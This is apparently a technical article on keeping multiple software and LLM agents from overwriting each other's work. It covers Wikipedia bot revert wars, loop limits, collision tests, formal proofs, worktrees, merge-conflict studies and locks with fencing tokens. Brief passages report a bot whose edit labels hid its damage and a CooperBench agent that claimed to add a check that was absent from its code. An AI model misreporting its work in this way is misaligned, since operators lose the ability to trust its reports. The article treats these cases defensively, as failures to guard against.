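Some Wikipedia bots have been caught in revert wars. In July 2016, AnomieBOT repaired broken references while Cyberbot II, because of a bug, kept breaking them. This produced 41 reverts in four days on one page, and 396 across 15 pages. Cyberbot II labelled its edits "Rescuing 1 sources" throughout, so anyone relying on those labels would not have noticed the problem.

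Another war ran from April 2010 to October 2012. Mathbot wrote links in a longer form than necessary, and FrescoBot shortened them every month or two. Nobody noticed for more than two years.

Counting reverts is therefore only a first step, since an alarm on every revert would be right only 0.5% to 4% of the time. Geiger and Halfaker also tried a stricter filter, which kept only reverts made within 180 days and only where the same two bots had reverted each other more than once on the page. By their figures, about 30,600 reverts remained. Roughly 3,000 of those were known fights or cases they couldn't rule out, and the rest, about nine in ten, were routine.

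Researchers separated the routine cases of bots undoing each other's edits by matching more than 60 patterns in the edit descriptions and checking samples by hand. Agent operators can make planned rollbacks and migrations easier to recognise by requiring a task identifier with every write and having the software attach it instead of the model.

The percentages may not carry over to language-model agents. Wikipedia's bots generally needed approval for a specific task before they could edit articles, and many companies have no equivalent approval process. Both studies also relied on exact matches of whole pages, so they would have missed an edit that reversed another using different wording.

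### Automatic stops

Wikipedia limits revert wars among its human editors with the three-revert rule. Its edit warring policy forbids anyone from making more than three reverts on one page within 24 hours. Partial reverts count, even if each concerns different material, but consecutive reverts by one person count as one. The limit covers all of a person's accounts combined. Reverting obvious vandalism is exempt. Anyone who breaks the rule risks a block, typically for 24 hours. The policy also treats a fourth revert just after the 24 hours as a likely violation, and administrators can act against slower wars that never reach the limit. No software enforces the rule, so somebody has to notice and report violations.

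In the timeout example, the rule would stop B at 10:10, on its fourth revert. A wrote 60 at 10:00 and would have made only three reverts by then, so the timeout would stay at 60. If B had run first, A would have reached the limit first. A limit that stops one agent therefore lets whichever agent started first win. For agents, it is better to count all reverts to the region and, once they reach the limit, stop everyone from writing to it.

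Cloud providers stop some loops automatically. Lambda, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), runs a customer's function whenever a given event occurs, such as a message arriving in a queue. If the function writes its result to the same queue, it triggers itself again. According to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*, each event carries a count of how many times it has triggered the function, and after about 16 runs in one chain, Lambda blocks the next. AWS (2023) introduced this safeguard for loops among three of its services, and AWS (2026) extended it to all its commercial regions, where it is on by default.

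Agents that start in response to each other's edits could pass on a similar count. The method fails when something in the loop drops the count. AWS warns that Lambda can't detect a loop that passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database. Agents that check a shared file on a schedule have the same problem, since nothing connects agent A's run at 09:20 with agent B's edit at 09:10. Their count has to be stored with the region of the file they edit.

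An even simpler safeguard is a retry limit, which caps how often a program repeats a failed step. AWS's message queues, for example, set a message aside after it fails a chosen number of times. This protects against an agent that never succeeds, but it doesn't stop a revert war, because each agent succeeds on its first attempt. In the timeout example, a limit of five tries per run would never take effect.

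### Choosing a limit and what to leave behind

A low limit interrupts useful exchanges, such as a reviewer asking for a second correction, while a high one lets agents waste money and disturb a live system. The operator can estimate the trade-off from old logs. Let p be the share of exchanges that would never end on their own, and let q be the chance that a harmless exchange continues for one more revert. After k further reverts, the probability that the exchange is endless is

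p / (p + (1 − p)qᵏ).

If p is 5% and q is one half, this probability is 30% after three reverts, 63% after five and 93% after eight. An operator might send a warning after three reverts and stop the agents after eight. Stopping after two or three would be more sensible for actions that are expensive or hard to reverse, such as deployments or messages to customers, despite the false alarms.

The period for counting reverts should depend on how often the agents run. FrescoBot visited every month or two, so a 24-hour window would never have contained more than one of its reverts. Counting reverts over the last ten or twenty turns works for both fast and slow agents.

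When the limit is reached, ordinary code outside the models should block all the agents involved from writing to the disputed region, while letting them continue working elsewhere. A version of the region must also be chosen, because the last one written is there only by chance. The version from before the exchange is often a reasonable choice, provided it meets any safety or legal requirements. In the timeout example, this would restore 30, which complies with company policy but leaves two tests failing. The operator should choose a fallback in advance in case the earlier version is dangerous.

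Whatever stops the agents should also record the competing versions, each agent's condition, and the checks that each version fails, because whoever settles the dispute will need them. Lambda similarly sends a stopped event to a separate queue for inspection, if the customer has set one up. AWS warns customers not to choose a queue that triggers the same function, because that would start another loop. For the same reason, a dispute report shouldn't go to a task list that the same agents take work from.

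The alert also needs to arrive promptly. AWS's emails about a stopped loop can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, but the stop appears in its monitoring data immediately.

### Testing with tasks built to collide

Before releasing a group of agents, developers can give them pairs of tasks designed to conflict. Each test needs a written condition for the final state, and ordinary code checks after the run whether that condition is met. Asking the agents whether they succeeded isn't enough, as the faulty canary case showed.

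A useful set covers each of the three causes of endless undoing, plus a pair of tasks that shouldn't conflict at all.

| Pair of tasks | Condition for passing |
|---|---|
| Set x to half of y, and set y to half of x, once each, from 64 | x = 32 and y = 16, or x = 16 and y = 32 |
| Keep T at 10 or below, and keep T at 8 or above | T is between 8 and 10 and stays unchanged for ten more turns |
| Keep the timeout at 60 or above, and keep it at 30 or below | The timeout is at the agreed fallback, a report names both conditions, and nobody writes to the setting after the stop |
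| Edit two unrelated functions in one file | Both edits are present and no alarm has sounded |

In the third test, no value can satisfy both agents, so they pass by stopping properly. The last test measures false alarms. The requirement of ten more turns matters for standing goals, because a test that ends as soon as T reaches 9 would miss an agent that changes it a minute later.

Agents that run at the same time may avoid a collision by luck, so the test should force the timing that causes one. It can delay A's write until B has read the old value, or start B from an outdated copy. Sieve, a tool for testing Kubernetes controllers, similarly disturbs a controller's view of the cluster in ways the controller should tolerate, then compares how the cluster develops with and without the disturbance. *Automatic Reliability Testing For Cluster Management Controllers* (2022) reports that Sieve found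 46 serious bugs in ten popular controllers, with a false-positive rate of 3.5%. This comparison works less well for language models, because their runs differ even without interference. Checking the written final condition avoids that problem.

Each pair also needs many runs. It takes 29 clean ones to rule out a failure rate of 10% with 95% confidence.

### Proving that a system reaches its goal and stays there

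Tests sample a few runs, whereas a formal proof covers every run that a mathematical model allows. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Anvil*, developed a way to prove that a Kubernetes controller does its job. Their requirement, eventually stable reconciliation, has two parts. The controller must eventually bring the cluster to the desired state, and must then keep it there. They write this as

∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)).

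Here d describes a desired state, desire(d) means that the user currently wants d, and match(d) means that the cluster fits d. The symbol □ means "from now on, always", and ◇ means "now or at some later time". In words, if the user stops changing the request, the cluster will eventually match it permanently.

The order of the symbols in ◇□match excludes revert wars. In the timeout example, the payment tests pass after every edit by A, so A's condition becomes true again and again, which logicians write as □◇match. But it never becomes permanently true, so ◇□match fails. A test that checks only whether the payment tests passed at some point would pass despite the sixty-edit exchange.

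Sun and colleagues found a revert war when they couldn't prove that their controller for RabbitMQ, a system that passes messages between programs, would keep the cluster in its desired state. A naming rule could give the same name to network services belonging to two separate RabbitMQ installations. The controller would then keep altering the shared service to suit one installation, then the other, and never finish. The researchers had copied the rule from the official RabbitMQ controller, which had the same bug. Giving the services different names fixed it.

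This kind of proof takes considerable work. Sun and colleagues spent about two and a half person-months building and verifying each of three controllers, and wrote 4.5 to 7.4 lines of proof for every line of code. Later testing still found a bug in one of them, because their description of an outside system was incomplete.

The proofs also assume that faults eventually stop and that certain built-in controllers eventually stop making competing updates. Custom controllers outside the model could still conflict with a verified one. For a group of separately designed agents, similar proofs would require assuming much of what the operator wants to find out, which is whether the agents eventually stop undoing each other's changes.

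A language model has no written repair rule to use in such a proof, but the code that controls its access does. This code can limit a region to eight exact returns to earlier states, whatever the models do, by refusing any write that would be the ninth. A cap on total writes also limits reworded edits. Both limits are safety properties, so they can guarantee that a revert war will end, but not that the agents will finish their work.

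## Dividing the work and giving each agent its own copy

Agents can't overwrite each other's work if no two of them can write to the same place. An operator can arrange this by giving each agent its own files, its own fields within a shared record, or its own copy of the whole artifact. But agents also rely on content they only read, and separate write areas don't stop other agents from changing it.

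### Separate files

Many developers who run agents in parallel already divide the files among the agents. Of the 14 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026), 11 split their code and tasks so that the agents would not touch each other's outputs. One set no such boundaries and resolved the conflicts afterwards.

If each file has only one writer, a revert war over a single file is impossible. In the timeout example, suppose the operator lets only agent A write to the settings file. The timeout then stays at 60. Agent B still finds a policy violation every twenty minutes but can only report it. The edits stop because the operator has given A's goal priority, perhaps without meaning to.

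Agents can still livelock when each writes only to its own file. Suppose the agents in the halving example have standing goals, and A writes only to a file containing x while B writes only to a file containing y. Each edit breaks the other agent's condition, so the exchange continues as before.

Whether the agents settle therefore depends on which files each condition refers to, as well as on who writes where. If n agents take turns, they settle within n rounds provided they can be numbered so that agent i's condition involves only the files of agents 1 to i, and agent i can always satisfy it by changing its own file. Agent 1 makes at most one repair, after which its file never changes. Agent 2 then needs at most one more repair, and so on. This argument fails if the conditions refer to each other in a circle.

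Stale reads can also do damage without any circle. In the earlier example of the renamed helper function, the program crashed even though each agent wrote only to its own file.

*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) reduces this risk by controlling when each agent starts. A manager agent works out which parts of the code depend on which others. It assigns a part only after other agents have finished everything that part depends on and merged it into the main version. It gives files that depend on each other in a circle to the same agent. This approach loses some parallelism because agents may sit idle until the parts they need are ready.

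### A task that would not divide: the C compiler

Work is easy to divide when it consists of many unrelated pieces. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, describes an Anthropic project from February 2026 that started with unrelated pieces and then reached a task with no obvious way to divide it. Sixteen agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates C source code into instructions a processor can run. They produced 100,000 lines of code over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, for just under $20,000.

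Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and no manager assigned tasks. An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as `parse_if_statement.txt`, to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git, the version control system, accepted only one claim, and the other agent had to pick another task. After finishing, the agent merged in the others' changes, uploaded its own changes, and deleted the claim. Merges often produced conflicts, but the agents could usually resolve them.

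This worked while there were hundreds of independent tests to fix. Once the compiler passed 99% of them, each agent tried to compile a different open-source program. Then the agents moved on to compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and that is effectively one enormous test. Claiming tasks no longer helped, because all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it in their own ways, and overwrote each other's fixes.

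Carlini used GCC, an established compiler known to handle the kernel correctly, to split the problem. A new test program compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the bug was not in those remaining files. If it failed, the test program recompiled some of them with GCC to narrow down the cause. Different agents could then fix different bugs in different files.

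Random selection tends to give the agents different bugs to fix. Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 of the kernel's files, and each agent uses it to compile a random 5% of all the files. Each agent gets one bad file on average, and two agents rarely get the same one. The method is much worse at finding files that fail only in combination, because a given pair lands in the same sample only about once in 400 tries. Carlini needed a further search technique to find the pairs that failed this way.

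Giving agents separate tasks also didn't guarantee that their changes wouldn't affect each other. Near the end, new features frequently broke existing ones, so Carlini added automatic tests to block changes that did this. Some agents had roles that covered the whole program, such as removing duplicate code or making the compiler faster. Dividing work by role gives agents different goals, but any two of them may still edit the same file.

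### Fixed statements: the Fermat proof

In August 2026, dozens of agents at Anthropic wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. They used Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step of a proof, and produced 13 million lines of code in 11 days. The agents avoided many stale reads by relying on things that could not change.

Earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents made some early progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group that helped build the platform for the successful run, reports that the agents also duplicated work. About 7% of the final proof, excluding boilerplate, came from these attempts.

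The successful run used a platform called Prove2Me. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, explain that when several agents fill gaps in a shared set of proof files, their contributions depend on one another and interfere. The platform therefore stores each theorem's statement separately from its proofs:

1. An agent publishes a statement, such as a lemma that a larger proof will need. Nobody can edit it afterwards.
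2. Any agent can submit a proof, and the computer checks that it proves exactly that statement.
3. A proof may rely on published statements that nobody has proved yet. The larger theorem counts as proved once all of them are.

An agent that relies on a lemma can't read an outdated version of it, because its statement never changes. The agent doesn't need to know how another agent is proving the lemma, or whether that agent has started. Two proofs of the same statement can coexist, so agents have no reason to overwrite one with the other.

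Agents make corrections by adding new statements. In another project on the platform, one agent planned a proof around a statement that a second agent then disproved. The first agent published a new statement, under a new name, that included the missing condition. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that during the Fermat run, other agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

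Fixed statements don't prevent duplication, because two agents can publish the same lemma in incompatible forms. Chen and colleagues therefore require agents to search for an existing statement first, and they have a person choose one official version of each key lemma.

It is uncertain how much of the improvement came from the platform, because Anthropic switched to it after the failures without running a controlled comparison. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the platform's effect from that of newer models in their own projects.

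The method also suits mathematics unusually well because a formal statement specifies everything that another proof may rely on. A paragraph of prose has no such interface. The nearest equivalent in ordinary software is a function's signature, which lists its inputs and outputs, but an agent can change what the function does without changing the signature.

### Separate fields in one record

Sometimes two agents need to change different parts of the same record. Kubernetes, the cluster software from earlier examples, has a system for this that was developed in response to conflicts between conventional programs.

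A typical conflict concerns the replica count, the number of copies of a service the cluster should run. An autoscaler raises or lowers this number as demand changes, while a deployment tool keeps the cluster matched to a configuration file that may contain its own replica count. Red Hat's *Failure creating minimum HPA replicas via Argo CD in RHOCP 4* describes a case in which the file specified one copy and the autoscaler required at least two. The deployment tool kept resetting the number to one, so the cluster created and terminated copies endlessly, though the autoscaler showed no errors.

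Kubernetes' *Horizontal Pod Autoscaling* recommends removing the replica count from the configuration file when an autoscaler is running. If you remove it before the autoscaler has set a count, Kubernetes falls back to the default of a single replica, and a busy service loses most of its replicas.

A feature described in Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* makes the handover safer by recording which program owns each field. When a program uses this feature to change a field that another program owns, the server refuses and reports a conflict. In an example from Kubernetes' *Server Side Apply Is Great And You Should Be Using It* (2022), the file asks for 3 copies and the autoscaler wants 10. A safe handover would go like this:

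| Step | Replica count | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| The deployment tool applies the file, which asks for 3 | 3 | Deployment tool |
| The autoscaler sets the count to 10 | 10 | Autoscaler |
| The tool applies the file again, and the server refuses | 10 | Autoscaler |
| Someone removes the count from the file, and the tool applies it | 10 | Autoscaler |

A program that runs into a conflict can also adopt the current value and become a joint owner of the field, or force its own value and take over ownership.

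Forcing changes can bring the revert war back. Kubernetes recommends that controllers always force their changes, because most cannot handle a refusal. The older method of updating a record never rejects a change over ownership. Two controllers that both set the replica count can therefore still overwrite each other's values, despite the ownership records.

The advice for deployment tools is to report conflicts to a person instead of forcing their changes. These tools can change anything in the cluster, so they might conflict with any controller or undo an emergency fix that an engineer made by hand. A language-model agent with broad permissions poses similar risks, and it can write a useful report. However, it might use the force option to finish its task, so it is safer for the operator to withhold that permission.

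How much ownership helps depends on the cause of the conflict. Strimzi (2026), a Kubernetes project, adopted this feature because its software could get into a loop with another program that modified the same records. After each change, Strimzi's software rebuilt the record from its own specification, which erased the other program's additions. This is a case of overshooting repairs, and both programs' changes can remain if each program writes only the fields it needs. In Red Hat's case, the goals were incompatible because one required the number to be one and the other required at least two, so ownership only determines which program's value is kept.

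Ownership can also help when a goal involves several fields. In the retry example, a 15-second timeout satisfies both agents if there are two retries instead of three. They reach that state without reverting each other's changes if B owns the timeout and A owns the number of retries. If B also required three retries, dividing the fields would not help.

### Separate copies merged later

Git can give each agent a worktree, a separate folder with its own copy of the project. Each worktree has its own branch, or line of changes, and the agent's work stays there until someone merges it into the main branch. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) notes that conflicts then arise during merging, when git can report them, rather than while the agents are working, when they may silently damage each other's files.

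To merge two branches, git compares both with the version they started from. If only one branch changed a passage, git keeps that change. If both changed the same passage in different ways, it reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person or an agent.

Geng and Neubig tested worktrees on two sets of programming tasks. In Commit0-Lite, agents write Python libraries from scratch, and in PaperBench they write code to reproduce the results of research papers. The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores out of 100.

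| Arrangement | Commit0-Lite | PaperBench |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53.1 | 57.2 |
| Several agents in one folder, with instructions to keep apart | 56.1 | 55.5 |
| Several agents in separate worktrees | 59.1 | 63.3 |

On Commit0-Lite, the agents in worktrees cost more than four times as much as the single agent and took more than twice as long. It is also uncertain whether worktrees work better than instructions, since *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage on Commit0-Lite with a slightly newer model.

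### How often separate copies conflict

Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, measured how often agents' branches clash in public projects. They examined 33,596 pull requests (proposals to merge a branch) by five coding agents in 2,807 projects, from December 2024 to July 2025. Of these, 79.4% were open at the same time as another pull request in the same project, by either the same agent or a different one.

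Ten very active projects accounted for 91.4% of all the overlapping pairs, so the researchers took one pair from each project and merged the two branches. They could test 716 pairs:

| Pair of pull requests | Pairs tested | Pairs with a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Both by the same coding agent, such as Codex | 601 | 19.8% |
| By different coding agents | 115 | 41.7% |

Pairs by different agents made up only 0.5% of the overlapping pairs, so the lower rate is more typical. But ten open branches form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 19.8% chance of conflict, about nine will conflict on average.

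About 42% of the conflicts concerned whole files. Either one agent had changed a file that the other deleted, or both had created the same file with different contents. These conflicts can be harder to settle than conflicts over a single line, because the agents have made different decisions about how to organise the program.

*AgenticFlict* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared each pull request with the main branch instead of with another pull request, and found conflicts in 27.67% of the 107,026 it tested. It included only pull requests that were still open or had closed without a merge, because git doesn't preserve conflicts that people resolve before merging. The rate for all agent pull requests could therefore be quite different.

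Their figures also show that small changes conflict less often. Among pull requests that changed around two lines, 9.9% conflicted, compared with almost 30% at 25 lines and about a third at 46 to 185 lines. Part of the difference is probably because large changes also stay open longer. Agents can lower the risk by merging after each small piece of work.

### Clean merges that break the program

Git compares text, so it can't detect a semantic conflict, in which the edits merge without error but contradict each other in meaning or break the program. The renamed helper function is an example. Git would merge the two edits because they are in different files. Both conflict rates above therefore leave out semantic conflicts.

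*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) checked both whether two agents' changes could be merged and whether the merged program worked. In each of its 652 tasks, two agents had to add different features to the same software library. They worked in separate copies but could message each other. The researchers then merged the two sets of changes, using a small model to remove conflicts that only involved formatting, and ran the tests for both features.

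Pairs of agents based on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 25% of tasks. A single agent that built both features succeeded about twice as often. The goals were always compatible, because the researchers had written a version of each library that contained all the features and passed all the tests. In a smaller trial of 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may coordinate better.

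Messages between agents reduced merge conflicts for most of the models but did not significantly raise the success rate. When an agent sent a plan in its first message, 29.4% of runs had a merge conflict, compared with 51.5% otherwise. In one case, the agents agreed on who would edit which lines but still failed because they had never discussed which parameter values their code should use.

The researchers also read 50 failed runs. In 42% of them, the main cause was that an agent had been told what its partner was doing but carried on as if it hadn't. In another 32%, an agent had not done what it promised. One agent reported adding a check at particular lines, but the check was missing from the merged code. Its partner couldn't verify the report because the two were working in separate copies.

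Separate copies make stale reads last longer. An agent in a shared folder can see another agent's latest edit by reopening the file, while an agent in a worktree sees the project as it was when its branch began until it brings in newer changes. Running all the tests after each merge catches many of the resulting errors, but only those that the tests cover.

### How late merging can restart a conflict

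If two agents have conflicting standing goals, worktrees can prevent git from detecting a revert war. Suppose the timeout on the main branch is 45 seconds, which neither agent in the timeout example accepts. Each agent starts its own branch. A changes the timeout to 60 and merges. B changes it to 30, and git reports a conflict because both agents edited the same line. Someone resolves the conflict by choosing 30.

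Twenty minutes later, A starts a fresh branch from the main branch, finds the value set to 30, and changes it to 60. Nobody else has edited the line since then, so git merges the change without reporting a conflict. B then starts its own fresh branch and changes the value back to 30. The revert war continues undetected because the agents are now taking turns.

An automatic check at the merge can stop this by running both agents' tests and rejecting any change that makes a passing test fail. Once A has merged 60, the payment tests pass, so the check rejects B's 30. The main branch stops changing, although the policy violation remains and the result depends on which agent merged first.

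In one-off tasks, an agent may have to start resolving conflicts with the main branch again because another agent has merged a new conflicting change in the meantime. If ten agents have all changed the same function, and every waiting agent updates its branch after each merge, they may have to resolve conflicts 45 times (9 + 8 + … + 1). A merge queue, which handles branches one at a time, can reduce this to nine. Without a set order, a slow agent may starve, meaning that other agents keep merging first and it never gets to merge its own work.

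### Systems that can't be copied

A worktree copies the code but not the systems the code uses. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* points out that agents in separate worktrees may still share databases, outside services and network ports, the numbered channels through which programs communicate. If two agents test their code against the same database, one may delete records the other's test needs. For testing, developers can give each agent a temporary database and its own range of ports.

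This is much harder with a live system. Customers keep placing orders while an agent works on its copy of the database, so the copy soon becomes outdated. Merging the copy back can also produce wrong results that look fine. Suppose an account holds $100, and two agents each pay out $80, working on separate copies. Both copies show a balance of $20. Because the two changes are identical, a git-style merge would accept $20 as the new balance, although $160 has left the account.

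For some actions, giving an agent its own copy doesn't help. If an agent repairs a copy of a cluster, the real services stay broken until someone applies the same repair to them. Once an agent has sent an email to a customer, the email can't be held on a branch for approval.

Teams can get part of the benefit by keeping the cluster's configuration in git. Agents then edit and merge copies of the configuration, and a single deployment tool applies the result to the live cluster. But autoscalers and other controllers still write to the cluster directly. If the merged configuration contains a replica count, the deployment tool and the autoscaler can start overwriting each other's value again.

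## Locks and leases

Some shared artifacts can't be copied, so agents have to take turns using them. A lock lets one agent use an artifact and keeps others out until that agent releases it. The agents in Carlini's compiler project used a simple kind of lock, in which each claim file kept other agents off one task.

### Shared and exclusive locks

Databases commonly use two kinds of lock. An agent needs a shared lock to read an artifact and an exclusive lock to write to it. Any number of agents can hold shared locks on the same artifact, but while one agent holds an exclusive lock, no other agent can hold a lock of either kind.

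| Another agent already holds | A request to read | A request to write |
|---|---|---|
| No lock | Goes ahead | Goes ahead |
| A shared lock | Goes ahead | Waits |
| An exclusive lock | Waits | Waits |

Locking each operation separately isn't enough. The two agents that each pay $80 from a $100 account could still both see the full balance if they released the lock between reading and writing.

Two-phase locking closes this gap. An agent acquires locks in the first phase and releases them in the second, and it can't take a new lock after releasing one. If agents lock everything they read or write, every run that finishes under this rule is serializable. In the version that Lyu and colleagues tested, agents keep all their locks until the task is done, so an agent may hold them for minutes or hours, mostly while waiting for the model's output.

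### How two readers deadlock

Two-phase locking can make agents deadlock over a single document. Suppose A and B both read it before deciding what to change.

| Time | What happens | Locks on the document |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | A reads it | A shared |
| 09:01 | B reads it | A shared, B shared |
| 09:04 | A asks to write and waits for B to release | A shared, B shared |
| 09:05 | B asks to write and waits for A to release | A shared, B shared |

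Neither agent can release its lock before it finishes, and neither can finish before the other releases.

Lyu and colleagues recorded a similar deadlock when they ran the canary tasks under two-phase locking. Agent A had listed the cluster's services, and its shared lock covered the whole list, including any service that someone might add. Agent B had read the geo service's image. B then needed to add the canary to the list, while A needed to change geo, so the two deadlocked after about 16 seconds.

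The software detected the circle and chose B as the victim. It undid B's work, cleared its context and restarted it, and B had to wait again until A finished. The canary ended up on the good image, but the run took 53.1 seconds, compared with 50.2 seconds when the agents ran one after the other. Deadlocks were common enough across the ten workloads (0.81 per trial) that locking saved almost no time.

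Restarting a victim is harder with agents than with database transactions. Lyu and colleagues could restart agents because each tool came with a script that reversed its effects, but some actions, such as sending an email, can't be reversed. Restarts can also cause livelock if the same agent keeps losing and starting again. The researchers therefore ended any trial in which an agent had to restart five times in a row.

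An agent that might write to a document can avoid the two-reader deadlock by taking an exclusive lock before reading. Other agents then cannot read the document until the first agent releases the lock, even if it changes nothing.

Çalıkyılmaz, Groppe and colleagues (2026) designed the *OptiMA* framework for systems with more than a hundred agents. A task must obtain every lock it needs before it starts, and it releases them only after it ends. The team chose this strict rule to have as few aborted tasks as possible, because some actions, such as buying a ticket, can't be undone.

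### Leases and fencing tokens

If an agent crashes while holding an ordinary lock, it can block the others indefinitely. A lease avoids this. *PaxosLease* (2012) defines it as a lock with an expiry time, after which others can acquire it even if the holder never released it.

But a lease can expire before its holder has finished. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that pauses while holding a lease, for example during a memory cleanup that takes several minutes. When the program resumes, it may write without noticing that another program has taken over. An agent can run into this problem even when nothing malfunctions, because a single inference step may last longer than the lease.

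The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases every time the lock service grants the lease. Agents send the number with each write, and the store rejects a write if it has already processed one with a higher number. The timeline below uses Kleppmann's token numbers and a 30-second lease.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | A gets the lease with token 33, reads the file and starts generating an edit |
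| 09:00:30 | A's lease expires while the model is still running |
| 09:00:32 | B gets the lease with token 34 and reads the file |
| 09:00:50 | B writes with token 34, and the store accepts |
| 09:00:55 | A sends its edit with token 33, and the store refuses |

Without tokens, A would have overwritten B's edit at 09:00:55. Checking the time just before writing would not reliably prevent this, because the delay could come after the check. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

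This scheme has a gap if the store records new tokens only when it receives writes. If A's edit had arrived at 09:00:40, the store would have accepted it because B had not yet written anything. B would then have overwritten A's edit with one based on the older text. The store can prevent this by recording token 34 when B reads the file or when the lock service grants B the lease.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) places the token check at the thing being changed, such as the head of a git branch, or at a gateway that every write must pass through. A check by the program that assigns the work isn't enough, because that program may be wrong about which agents are still running. An edit with a current token can still be incorrect, so it also has to pass the usual tests.

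Fencing can't reverse an action that has already happened. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) notes that a lease's expiry does not undo an effect that an agent has already sent out. If A ordered a payment before its lease expired, B must find out whether the payment went through before ordering another.

Not every lock needs this much protection. Kleppmann distinguishes locks that save effort from locks that keep data correct. If a task claim fails and two agents write separate versions of the same function, the result is mainly wasted work, so a simple lock is probably adequate. If two agents might change the same live database, the database should check tokens.

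### Cursor's twenty agents

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tried locks while running large groups of agents on a single project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes agents of equal rank that coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status, using a lock to prevent two agents from claiming the same one.

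Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty of them slowed to the throughput of two or three. Some failed while holding the lock, asked for a lock they already held, or changed the file without taking the lock. Lin's February follow-up, *Towards self-driving codebases*, puts the throughput at that of one to three agents and adds that more prompting did not help. Cursor eventually switched to having planning agents hand out the tasks.

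Lin doesn't report how long the agents held the lock, but holding a lock for part of each task can cause such a slowdown. Suppose a task takes an agent an hour, not counting waits, and the agent holds one shared lock for 24 minutes of it. Only one agent can hold the lock at a time, so the group can finish at most 60/24 = 2.5 tasks an hour, the work of 2.5 agents, however many agents it has. With twenty agents, at least 17.5 are waiting on average.

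If agents hold the lock for a fraction f of each task, their total throughput cannot exceed that of 1/f agents. The throughput of two or three agents would correspond to holding the lock for a third to a half of each task. Claiming a task should take far less time. If it took one minute of an hour-long task, the limit would be 60 agents. Cursor's results are therefore evidence against letting agents hold a shared lock while they work, but not against briefly locking a task list.

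### A comparison across 900 sessions

*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Systems* (Khan, 2026) compares locking with snapshot isolation and with no control. In Khan's version of snapshot isolation, agents work without locks, but the software rejects an agent's write if anything that agent read has since changed.

Khan ran each method 100 times on each of three workloads, all with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

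- **Edit and review.** An editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes to it, so without any control a stale read is practically guaranteed.
- **Plan and execute.** A planner writes a plan, and an executor reads it afterwards.
- **Triage.** A reporter writes a ticket, a second agent reads it and sets a priority, and an engineer reads both and writes a resolution.

The table shows the share of sessions in which a detector found a stale read.

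| Method | Edit and review | Plan and execute | Triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 0% | 33% |
| Locking | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Snapshot isolation | 0% | 0% | 3% |

The remaining 3% came from agents that read without writing. In three triage sessions, the reporter wrote the ticket twice. The second agent read the first version and handed over to the engineer without writing anything, so the software had no write to check.

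Locking looks best in this table, but Khan's software silently dropped any operation that couldn't get a lock instead of making the agent wait. In the edit-and-review workload, neither locking nor snapshot isolation allowed stale reads, but both discarded the reviewer's write in all 100 sessions, after the model had already generated it. In an earlier test with 700 scripted runs, locking dropped 285 operations and snapshot isolation refused 145.

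Khan repeated the 900 sessions to measure their cost, and ran them again with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Locking cost about the same as no control in the first two workloads. In triage it cost 62% more with GPT-4o and 124% more with Claude. The median triage session with Claude also took 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5. Khan attributes the extra cost to waiting and retrying between stages. Snapshot isolation showed no clear difference in this comparison, but a more sensitive test showed that it used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that models process) in plan and execute.

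These figures don't include redoing discarded work, so they probably understate what it would take to save every agent's contribution. The stale-read rates also depend heavily on how Khan designed the workloads. The same detector found no stale reads in 600 logs from existing multi-agent systems, few of which had agents reading and writing shared data.

### Designing locks for agents

Cursor's agents had to remember to take and release the lock themselves. Building locking into the tool that edits the artifact is safer. The tool can take the lock before the agent's first read, attach the fencing token to each write, and release the lock when the task ends. If the agent asks for a lock it already holds, the tool can confirm that the agent has it. This protection fails if the agent can also change the file from a general command line, so the operator has to block that access.

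When a lock isn't available, the tool should report who holds it and when the lease expires. The agent can then work on something else or try again later, which it can't do if the tool silently drops its request.

The size of the locked unit is a trade-off. A lock on the whole repository is simple, but it makes agents wait even when their work is unrelated. Locks on single functions or settings let more agents work in parallel but may not cover everything a decision depends on. In the canary example, A's decision depended on the full list of services, so locks on the three services it repaired would not have been enough. If agents lock everything they read, even small units can add up to most of the repository.

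*Claim Plane* (2026) shows how cautious locking can remove the benefit of running agents in parallel. Its software required agents to make claims before writing and ran tasks one after another if their claims appeared to conflict, which happened in 87 of 90 runs. The estimated average time was 188.0 seconds, longer than the 181.4 seconds for always running one task at a time, because planning also took time. Unrestricted parallel work took 134.2 seconds but was the least reliable method when tasks conflicted.

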